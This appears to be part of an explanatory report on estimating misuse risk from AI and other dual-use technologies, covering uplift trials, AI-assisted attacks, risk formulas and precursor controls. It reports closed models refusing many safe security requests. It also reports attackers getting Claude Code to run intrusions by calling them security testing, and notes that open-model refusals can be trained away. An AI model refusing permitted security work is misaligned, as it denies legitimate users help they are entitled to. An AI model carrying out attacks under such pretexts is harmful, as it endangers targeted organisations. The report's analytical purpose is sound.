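| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

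On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse. Its completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the AI system having any effect from cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If four more AI users had finished, their group's rate would have been 10.4%, and AI would have appeared to raise the success rate by more than half. A difference of four people in a group of 77 could easily be luck. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few completions, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

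This also makes the objection about small steps more serious. If each new model helped beginners only modestly more than the last, trials of this size comparing each model with its predecessor could easily find no significant difference every time.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis is useful because it counts the partial success of people who completed some tasks but not the whole sequence. However, the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a measure fixed in advance. The results suggest that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a modest one is still plausible.

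The AI users also got further before they failed. A higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and in the cell task they succeeded about six days earlier. This could matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks, since someone who reaches the last step may finish on a later attempt.

Much of the difficulty seems to have been practical. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching. The AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when helping with assembly, and the beginners may have been unable to recognise these mistakes. People who used AI more did not do better in the cell task. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people in the other group became more convinced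 that it would have helped them.

The trial may overstate what a real attacker could do, because participants had a working laboratory and its supplies and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It may understate what an attacker could do now, because the models are more than a year old. Two in five participants who used AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, so a more practised user might have got more help from the same models.

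### Plans and computer tasks

Most other uplift studies ask people to write a plan or solve problems on a computer, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. Two early studies, both published in 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. Plans were about equally viable with and without AI, but the models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI compared 100 people, half of them biology experts and half students, with and without GPT-4. Accuracy scores with the model were 0.88 points out of ten higher for experts and 0.25 higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

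*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The beginners with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets with expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

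*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with Hong and colleagues' trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible because digital analysis uses the kind of text and data that AI models handle. But the studies also measured different outcomes, correct answers in one and finished experiments in the other. A fourfold gain in accuracy need not make an attack four times as likely if the practical work still stops most people. The practical work may also become easier, since the same review reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on some laboratory automation tasks.

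The AI models often scored higher on their own than beginners did when using them. In those cases, the beginners either failed to get the models' best answers or overruled correct ones. A study of assisted beginners can therefore underestimate how much a model could help once people learn to use it or let it work on its own.

Amazon tested an unnamed model before release in the largest study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 non-experts and gave each a fictional attacker to play, with a fixed target and budget. One group planned with the model and another with only internet search. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

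Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological plans met all three conditions, and the biological plans showed the smallest gain. Amazon then added safeguards against the kinds of help it had found, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

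Requiring both gains was sensible because everyone who revised a plan had the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day to think. Comparing people who planned from scratch avoids this problem. But requiring both also makes it easier to miss real help, and all the scores depend on experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Experts rated many of the model's instructions as good as a specialist teacher's, including 69% of the assisted plans in the chemical domain. The study found no material uplift in that domain, so a model can give excellent instructions without adding much to what people can already find.

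Reflection AI's trial of Beam is the clearest example with 2026 models. Twenty people without scientific training spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

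Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives beginners material help with biological weapons. It had no comparison group working without AI, which would normally make that conclusion impossible to judge. The scores partly make up for this because such a group could not have scored below zero, so Beam cannot have raised its users' average by more than 0.4 points.

The conclusion is much weaker for Kimi K3, because one of its ten users scored 56. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is fair when estimating a typical user's gain. But an assessor worries about the rare attacker who succeeds, so the outlier may be the most important result in the trial. The sample is also very small: even if a quarter of all beginners could write a good plan with Beam, ten randomly chosen users would include none of them about 6% of the time.

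Beam scored 61% on a test of practical questions about dangerous pathogens, about twice the typical expert's score, so its poor results were not due to a lack of knowledge. Refusals may have held back some of its users. In another test, it refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, far more than most of the open models Reflection AI compared it with. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that anyone who has an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing. A trial of the model as released can therefore underestimate what a determined attacker would get from it.

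No group appears to have published a trial of beginners doing laboratory work with a model released in 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running such trials. Until results come out, the evidence on physical work comes from models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Cyber attacks

In computer security, the harmful ability is nearly the same as the useful one, because attackers look for the same flaws that defenders try to find and fix. Researchers can also test the attack itself on a copy of a real system, which nobody can do with a biological weapon.

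Most of these tests measure what an AI model can do alone, even when researchers use them to assess uplift. For instance, Liu and colleagues used security puzzles to judge how much AI would help a human attacker, but no humans took part. Testing the model alone may be a fair way to estimate uplift for unskilled attackers, because they could do almost nothing without it. The method doesn't work for skilled criminals, who could have carried out many of the attacks anyway and mostly save time.

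In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported how well AI models carried out whole attacks on two simulated networks, one belonging to a company and the other controlling industrial equipment. Taking over the company network required 32 steps. With the same amount of computation, a model released in August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. Using ten times as much computation improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the user. The industrial network was much harder, and the best attempt completed three of its seven steps.

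In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps on the company network in three of ten attempts. Two months earlier, Liu and colleagues had found that models consistently failed puzzles that needed long-term planning and rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues had tested an earlier generation of models. But they show that a cyber assessment can go out of date within months.

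The simulated networks were built to be breakable and had no defenders watching for an intruder, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. A success shows that a model can link many steps into one attack, which is worrying for poorly defended organisations. It is weaker evidence about a bank with a security team, where the model might set off an alarm after a few steps. The institute also did not compare people attacking the networks with and without AI.

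Anthropic has reported something closer to an uplift result. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's account of engineers with no security background who asked Mythos Preview for working attacks and had them by the next morning. This suggests a very large gain for such people. But Anthropic was describing its own model and staff, and it had no comparison group. Engineers at an AI company are also much better at using AI than most criminals.

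Saebo and colleagues' own work, a benchmark from November 2026, examines the boundary between help for defenders and help for attackers. They took 430 tasks based on known software flaws and divided each into three phases:

- **Analysis:** explain the flaw.
- **Proof of concept:** show that somebody can trigger it.
- **Exploit:** use it to achieve something harmful, such as taking data.

This gave 1,290 phases, which the researchers ran on ten AI models. Proofs of concept are hard to assess because some only crash a program while others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts therefore rated each one on a four-point scale for how little work remained to turn it into an attack.

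Saebo and colleagues then tested the scale by asking two models to build exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. Given proofs of concept from the top of the scale, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without them. This is a proper uplift experiment, although the help went to another AI model. It indicates that a model's refusal to write an exploit achieves little if the model will still write the most dangerous kind of proof of concept.

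Few of the models distinguished risky requests from safe ones well. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the requests the researchers considered safe. The three open models almost never refused, and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests the researchers could check. One closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused requests for low-risk proofs of concept more often than requests for high-risk ones.

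These success rates do not measure marginal risk. The tasks use known flaws, and many come from public collections that already include working exploits, so an attacker could often download an exploit for the same flaw. The rates matter because a model that can exploit a known flaw may also be able to exploit an unpublished one. The benchmark does not test that, and it cannot show what the closed models would have achieved without their filters. The researchers could check success in only 401 of the 1,290 phases, and they gave each model one attempt at each phase, whereas an attacker can keep trying.

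### Attackers who used AI

Records of real misuse avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they have no comparison group. An investigator who sees that an attacker used AI must still guess what the attacker would have done without it. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups now use AI tools in cyber operations. This shows that attackers find the tools worth using, which is some evidence of uplift but doesn't help much in estimating its size.

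The best-documented case is one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broken into a few of them. The attackers got the model to do the work by describing it as legitimate security testing. According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points in each attack.

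The group already had the skill to attack such targets and relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, so the AI system mainly added labour. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle have run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model's output sometimes included passwords that did not work or supposed secrets that were already public, and somebody had to check it. Anthropic did not say how many organisations the group would have attacked without AI. It had reasons to show that it catches attackers and to present its model as powerful, and outside experts complained that it published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

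The Las Vegas explosion of 1 January 2025 is a much weaker case for uplift. Police said that Matthew Livelsberger, a Special Forces soldier, had asked ChatGPT about explosives and other parts of his plan. OpenAI said it had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Even if that is correct, the chatbot may still have helped, since a direct answer can save hours of searching. But Livelsberger had military training and goods that anybody could buy, so he would probably have managed something similar with a search engine.

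In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of sending him chemicals. If they were right, the supplier's help was harder to replace than the chatbot's, because the bomber could have found information about explosives elsewhere but not another willing supplier.

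A chatbot can also affect whether somebody wants to attack. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion that encouraged his plan but did not meaningfully increase his technical ability. Uplift trials would miss this influence because they give volunteers a goal and measure only how well the volunteers pursue it. The influence is also very hard to establish from a single case, since Chail was mentally ill and might have acted without encouragement.

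These cases came to light because a company was monitoring its own service or police searched an attacker's devices. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, investigators may learn of it only after an attack, and only if they recover the computer. The record therefore probably misses many of the most careful attackers.

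## Combining likelihood and harm into a risk estimate

An uplift result measures only one part of a risk. An AI system that doubles attackers' chance of success adds almost no risk if nobody attempts the attack, but a great deal if each success could kill thousands. To compare such risks, an assessor must combine how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. US homeland security officials have long multiplied these three quantities, a method that works well for floods but much less well for terrorism.

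### The formula and an invented comparison

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat here means only the chance of an attempt in a given period, or the expected number of attempts if there may be several. Vulnerability is again the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attempt causes. If an assessor measures threat in attempts per year and consequence in deaths per successful attempt, multiplying all three gives the expected number of deaths per year, meaning the average over a very long run of similar years.

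The table uses invented figures to compare a purpose-built weapon with a repurposed tool.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built weapon | 0.02 | 5% | 5,000 | 5 |
| Repurposed tool | 2 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Purpose-built weapon, if AI doubles its chance of success | 0.02 | 10% | 5,000 | 10 |

On average, the tool kills twice as many people per year as the weapon, until AI makes the two averages equal. But attacks with the tool succeed about once a year, and attacks with the weapon about once in 1,000 years, or once in 500 with AI. Over the next decade, the tool would probably kill about 100 people, while the weapon would have about a 1% chance of killing anyone, or 2% with AI. An official who watched for those ten years would almost certainly see no deaths from the weapon and might conclude that it was harmless,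 although only the weapon could kill thousands of people at once.

AI could also add five expected deaths a year by raising the tool's chance of success from 50% to 75%. A developer who tested only for help with weapons would miss that increase, even though it is just as large.

Assessors sometimes report each danger's share of the total risk instead. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) defines a biological agent's relative risk as its expected consequences divided by those of all the agents together. DHS suggests that relative figures may be more useful to decision-makers than expected deaths, because the absolute numbers are so uncertain. But shares are easy to misread. In the invented example, AI raises the weapon's share from a third to a half, so the tool's share falls from two-thirds to a half even though the tool kills as many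 people as before.

### Terms that depend on one another

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula can misdirect defence spending, partly because it multiplies averages as if threat, vulnerability and consequence were independent.

Suppose guards are present at a site half the time, and attacks always fail when the guards are there and always succeed when they are away. The site's average vulnerability is 50%, so the formula predicts one success from two attempts a year. But if the attackers watch the site and strike only when the guards are away, both attempts succeed. At a second site, every attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding, so two attempts a year give an average of 1.2 successes. The formula ranks the second site as more dangerous, even though it has fewer successful attacks on average.

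The same problem arises with AI. If a model doubled the weapon's chance of success, more people might think the attack worth trying. If attempts also doubled, expected deaths would rise from 5 to 20 a year. An assessor who used the uplift result to update the vulnerability term but not the threat term would report 10.

Congress asked for an outside review of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis methods. The National Research Council's resulting *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it sensible to break risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

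Flood engineers have estimated risk by multiplying likelihood by harm for more than a century. They estimate how often a river reaches a given flow, how likely the levee is to fail and how much damage the water would do, and they can check their models against past floods. The method works for them largely because they don't face an attacker who looks for the weakest levee.

There is a good reply to part of this criticism. The multiplication is correct if each term depends on the one before it, so that the assessor estimates the chance of success for the people who would actually make the attempt, and then the harm in the cases where they succeed. At the guarded site, attackers who wait for the guards to leave have a 100% chance of success, so the formula correctly gives two successes. The council accepted that this can work in principle. However, it does not account for feedback, because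 once the site's owner changes the guards' hours, the attackers may change their plans too, and the estimate is out of date.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Suppose attackers make two attempts a year and can choose between two ordinary tools. Tool A works 50% of the time and tool B 40%, and a success with either kills 10 people. The attackers all use A, so they kill 10 people a year on average. The government can afford either to halve A's chance of success or to cut both tools' chances by 30%.

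| Defence | Expected deaths if attackers keep using A | Expected deaths if they switch to the better tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Halve A's chance of success | 5 | 8 |
| Cut both chances by 30% | 7 | 7 |

An official who assumes the number of attempts with A is fixed will concentrate the money on A and expect to save five lives a year. If the attackers switch away from A, he saves only two, and would have saved more by spreading the money.

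Cox recommends models that account for this switching. In these models, he says in a quotation in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the "defender predicts attacker's best response to defender's own actions" and then chooses the defence with that response in mind. The National Research Council also urged the department to consider alternatives to fixed probabilities, including game theory and methods that update the estimated threat as new evidence arrives.

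A toy example is enough to show that the formula can choose the wrong defence, but defenders of the older approach objected that it cannot show that game theory would work for a whole country. Their objection has some merit, because a game-theoretic model assumes that attackers know how well each tool works and will switch to the best one, whereas most terrorists have used familiar weapons for decades. If only half the attackers in the example switched to B, halving A's chance would leave 6.5 expected deaths a year, compared with 7 from spreading the money. Spreading the money is better only if more than two-thirds would switch.

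So the assessor still has to make a judgement, now about how attackers behave instead of how often they attack. This is some progress, because investigators can study what past attackers did after they met an obstacle.

### Probabilities from experts

The department's model for ranking bioterrorism risks shows what can go wrong when the numbers come mostly from judgement. The 2008 review said it "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until the department had corrected the model's faults. Two years later, the National Research Council found that the department had made only incremental changes. The model still needed far more expert estimates than existing knowledge of bioterrorism could support, and it was too complicated for outsiders to test properly.

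The council also criticised how officials collected judgements about threats to infrastructure. The department wanted the best terrorism experts but used whoever was available. The council advised officials to record the experts' assumptions and disagreements, and to track how often the experts were right. The Federal Emergency Management Agency responded to this weakness by cutting the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant programmes. This made the grants less sensitive to guesses about attackers, whether or not those guesses were accurate.

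Informed people can disagree widely about a threat. The Defense Science Board's *Reducing Vulnerabilities to Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, cites a 2005 survey of 132 specialists in national security and non-proliferation. More than half put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years above 30%, which the board said was 10 or 100 times what people used to think. No nuclear attack followed, but this does not prove the specialists wrong, since an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. Still, a tenfold disagreement about the threat leads to a tenfold disagreement about the risk, however carefully the assessor has estimated everything else.

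Ranges show the uncertainty in a risk estimate better than single numbers do. The National Research Council notes that even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, or more. If the estimates in the first invented comparison could each be three times too high or too low, the weapon would cause between about 1.7 and 15 expected deaths a year and the tool between about 3.3 and 30. These ranges overlap so much that an official should not move money from one threat to the other based only on the table's estimates of 5 and 10.

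In reality the tool's range would be much narrower, because two attempts a year give an analyst about 20 cases in a decade. Attempts with the weapon, at 0.02 a year, would occur only once every 50 years on average, so experts would have to supply both the estimate for the weapon and its range.

### A forecast of AI-enabled biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first as a baseline and then assuming that AI models had reached particular abilities.

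| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly chance | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column is a multiplication and gives a minimum, because the forecasts concern epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. It also uses the median expert's forecast, which may be far from the average. If five experts answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median would be 0.3% and the average about 2.3%. The median keeps one alarmed expert from dominating the result, but it understates the risk if that expert is right.

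Only the AI models' score on the virology test was measured. The experts estimated the baseline, the fivefold increase and the effect of the safeguards.

Most of the experts in the study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but further testing found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by the spring of 2025. The simplest reading is that the 1.5% estimate already applied by then. But the experts may have expected any AI system that could pass the test to be much more capable than o3, and some might have lowered their estimate of the danger on learning how soon a model passed.

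Five years without such an epidemic would be very weak evidence that the true yearly chance is 0.3% rather than 1.5%. The chance of getting through five years without one is 98.5% if the lower figure is right and still about 93% if the higher one is.

### Models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Cyber attacks happen far more often, so analysts have more to count. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model splits the threat term in two and measures harm in dollars:

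$$\text{Expected yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Because the formula multiplies its four factors, small increases compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the expected loss would slightly more than double.

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline, the risk without useful help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, they started with crime statistics. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, once had 193 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its software. From figures like this, they assumed about 700 affiliates across eight leading operations, then estimated how many were ten-person groups that attacked firms of this size in the way they modeled. Their estimate was about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Some of the fractions they used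 came from industry surveys and others were their own assumptions, so even the baseline depends partly on judgment.

Murray and colleagues estimated that there were about 10 groups, plausibly between 1 and 40, and that each made about 200 attempts a year, plausibly between 75 and 500. Multiplying the best guesses gives 2,000 attempts a year, while multiplying the two low figures gives 75 and the two high ones 20,000. Both numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so they used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to show how likely different totals are.

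To estimate how AI changes the risk, the study used two sets of security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. At the time, the best published AI results were 55% of tasks completed on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Experts then judged how an AI system able to do those tasks would change each factor in the risk estimate. The scores are measured, but nobody has measured how a higher score affects one of those factors, the number of ransomware gangs.

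For the model of small-firm ransomware, nine human experts made the estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Recruiting people for all nine models would have been slow and expensive, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human specialist looked for implausible answers.

The results suggested that the AI of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. That increase is plausible because AI writes convincing personal emails, but neither set of tasks tests whether a model can deceive people, so the result depends especially heavily on judgement.

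In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts said that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if nothing about the attackers has changed, so the method may have caused part of the fall in both scenarios.

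The simulated experts also gave more conservative estimates than the human ones. On the small-firm model, their estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the total increase could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

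The models have Cox's problem in reverse, because they assume that attackers improve and defenders don't. They also assume that no safeguards limit attackers' use of AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues defend them by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. The assumptions are reasonable for a warning about what could happen, but less so for a prediction of next year's losses.

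Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that critics could point to the number they disputed. This is an advantage over a rating such as "high", which two people can accept even if their estimates of the danger differ tenfold. The table separates the two AI studies' measurements from their judgments.

| Study | Measured | Judged |
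|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | AI scores on a virology test | The baseline chance of an epidemic, the effect of AI on it and the effect of safeguards |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber attacks | AI scores on security tasks, and some statistics on past crime | Much of the baseline, and how a given score changes the number, success and cost of attacks |

### When to use the average and when to use the worst plausible case

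Expected harm is the better basis for ranking when attacks are frequent, society can recover from each one, and past cases give a fair idea of the probabilities. Email fraud and most ransomware fit this description. A government that ranked them by their most spectacular cases would neglect the ordinary attacks that do most of the damage.

Some writers apply the same reasoning to terrorism as a whole. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes an argument that terrorism outside war zones does too little damage to justify large increases in spending. Terrorism deaths in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a level at which regulators begin to consider a danger unacceptable.

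The historical average of deaths per year is a useful corrective to fear, but it depends heavily on the years an analyst chooses. Terrorists killed 286 people in the United States from 2015 to 2019, or about 57 a year. One attack on the scale of September 11 every fifty years would add about 60 deaths a year, doubling the average, but most five-year periods would not include one. The average also gives no information about attacks larger than any in the record.

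The worst plausible case is a better guide than the average expected harm when a single attack could overwhelm hospitals, spread from person to person or cause irreversible damage. It is also better for deciding how much emergency capacity to build. For example, if a hypothetical weapon caused an average of five deaths a year but could kill 5,000 people in one day, hospitals prepared only for the average would be of little use in such an attack.

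The Defense Science Board came close to ranking this way. It compared 14 attack scenarios by damage in "equivalent casualties", which combined deaths, injuries and economic losses, and favoured measures that would do most against the worst scenarios. The three nuclear scenarios came top, at 650,000 to 850,000. The board thought the result would be unacceptable even after a hundredfold reduction, which would leave at least 6,500. A purpose-built weapon could still rank below a repurposed technology. A release of a stored industrial chemical scored 45,000, while sarin in an office building scored 8,000.

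Assessors who focus on the worst case can always imagine a worse one. The UK's National Risk Register limits this problem by using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely variations. For AI misuse, a case should count as plausible only if the assessor's threat model contains a complete path to the harm, including the steps where AI gives no help. Assessors have reason to look at the worst case when the probability is very uncertain, but they should not rank an attack that nobody could carry out above one that happens every year.

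An assessor can also report the chance of exceeding some level of harm alongside the average. Murray and colleagues say decision-makers may prefer that chance to an average. The yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 0.1% without AI and 0.2% with it for the invented weapon, and zero for the tool. With AI, the weapon and the tool each cause 10 expected deaths a year, so an official who saw only the averages would have no reason to treat them differently.

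## Choosing controls when most use is legitimate

A government can ban a purpose-built weapon such as a nerve agent and look for signs that anyone is making it. Banning fertiliser or AI would mean losing their benefits, so for these it needs controls that hinder attackers and leave nearly everyone else alone.

When most use is legitimate, there are four main kinds of control: restricting the few most dangerous inputs, checking the people who want them, watching for suspicious use, and protecting targets. Governments have tried the first three on explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals that people can use to make homemade explosives. Reinforced cockpit doors are an example of protecting a target.

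### Ranking the chemicals

A restriction has to start with a list. The Department of Homeland Security asked a committee of scientists and security specialists to draw one up for the United States, and the resulting report, the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), ranked 28 chemicals by three equally weighted criteria:

- whether the chemical suits vehicle bombs, bombs that a person carries, or both;
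- whether bombers have used it before;
- whether it is usable without other specific chemicals.

The committee put ten chemicals in the top group, ten in the middle one and eight in the lowest. It made an exception for one product with no record of use, placing it in the top group because bombers in Iraq had used something similar and the committee thought it might become a significant threat. This was sensible, since a criterion based on past attacks will always miss the first use of something new.

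The American ranking measures only danger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) also takes account of the volume of trade in a chemical and whether a weaker version would still serve lawful users but be much less useful to a bomber. Where it would, a government can restrict the stronger versions and let households keep buying the weaker ones. This approach does not help when lawful users need the same strength as bombers.

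Both lists leave out a lot. The American committee noted that a substantial majority of explosives incidents in the United States involve commercial explosives and similar products, not homemade ones. The EU regulation exempts fireworks, but Jacobs reports in *EU to introduce stricter rules for fireworks after appeal by the Netherlands* that criminals in the Netherlands often use heavy fireworks in attacks. Dutch police counted 1,525 attacks with explosives in 2025.

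### What the rules ask of buyers and sellers

The EU's first rules on precursors, which applied from September 2014, restricted sales of seven chemicals to the public. A ban was the default, but each country could choose licences or a register of buyers instead. Under the 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, countries can no longer choose a register. They can still issue licences for some of the restricted chemicals, but not for four that the EU decided the public had no legitimate reason to use at high strength.

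Licence applicants must show that they need the chemical. The authorities also consider whether a safer product would do, whether the applicant has a criminal record and how the chemical would be stored. Businesses need no licence, but the seller must ask for identification, the customer's trade and the intended use, judge whether the use fits the trade, and keep the details for 18 months. Shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, whether or not the sale goes ahead.

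Rules that treat businesses and the public differently are weak because they rely on sellers to tell the two apart. A part-time farmer with a small plot counts as a professional, which is fair to farmers but makes it harder for a shop assistant to judge who qualifies. Under the earlier rules, sellers complained that they could not reliably tell professionals from other customers. The man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, killing eight people, had posed as a commercial buyer.

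The American committee compared a ban, a licence and a register for sales to the public, assuming that businesses could still buy. The table shows some of its rankings.

| | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chemicals harder to get | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking suspicious buyers | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Public cost of running the scheme | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
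| Lawful use lost | Most | Middle | Least |
| Extra time spent on sales | Least | Middle | Most |

A ban does badly on tracking because it stops the sales that would have produced information. A licence yields fewer records than a register but better ones, since somebody has already vetted each buyer. A licence is at least as good as a register on every benefit, but it costs more to run. The National Academies committee could not say how much better one option was than another, and National Academies' *New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals* (2017) reported that none had emerged as the best. The choice depends on how much a country values hobbyists' freedom against information for detectives, and chemists have no special authority on that question.

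The burden of the European rules fell mostly on shops. Many of the chemicals are in household products, so retailers had to work out which items the rules covered and keep training new staff. Firms that sold across borders had to follow different rules in each country. Some shops stopped selling the products. The European Commission said the supply chain had reported no significant economic losses. Licence applications fell in some countries after the first year, which suggests that many customers found substitutes, though some may have given up a hobby. Shopkeepers free to refuse a sale can also turn people away out of prejudice, a harm that the American committee listed but could not estimate.

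### Whether the rules prevent attacks

There is reasonable evidence that the first European rules changed the market. The National Academies committee, which visited Brussels and London, reported that fewer precursors were on sale and that shops were reporting more suspicious transactions. The increase in reports could have come from shopkeepers being more alert or from more people trying to make bombs. The Commission attributed it to greater awareness. It also said that some countries had foiled possible attacks, but that it could not yet assess the effect on terrorism in more detail.

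A Commission report carried by EU Monitor names five attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester, all after the first EU rules on explosives precursors had taken effect. The EU concluded in 2019 that those rules had not adequately kept precursors from criminals. However, nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the rules, and a plotter who gives up because a shop refuses to serve him may never appear in any record.

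The UK government's impact assessment, *Explosive Precursors IA*, did not quantify the security benefits because the probability and cost of an attack were too hard to estimate. It also lacked good figures for how many businesses sold the chemicals and how many people used them at home.

When the benefit is this uncertain, an assessor can still calculate how many attacks a control would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Suppose a control costs lawful users £20 million a year and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The control would then have to save ten lives a year, which is about the same as preventing one attack as deadly as the Manchester bombing, which killed 22 people, every two years. These costs are invented, and counting injuries would reduce the number of attacks the control must prevent. But officials can more easily debate whether preventing one such attack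 every two years is believable than debate a probability nobody can estimate.

Attackers who change their methods make even that judgement harder. When the authorities in Northern Ireland controlled individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and did as much damage as before. The American committee therefore advised governments to control several chemicals together. It also warned that terrorists might turn from explosives to knives, guns or vehicles. Such a switch saves lives if the substitute is less deadly, but the lorry attack in Nice killed nearly four times as many people as the Manchester bomb.

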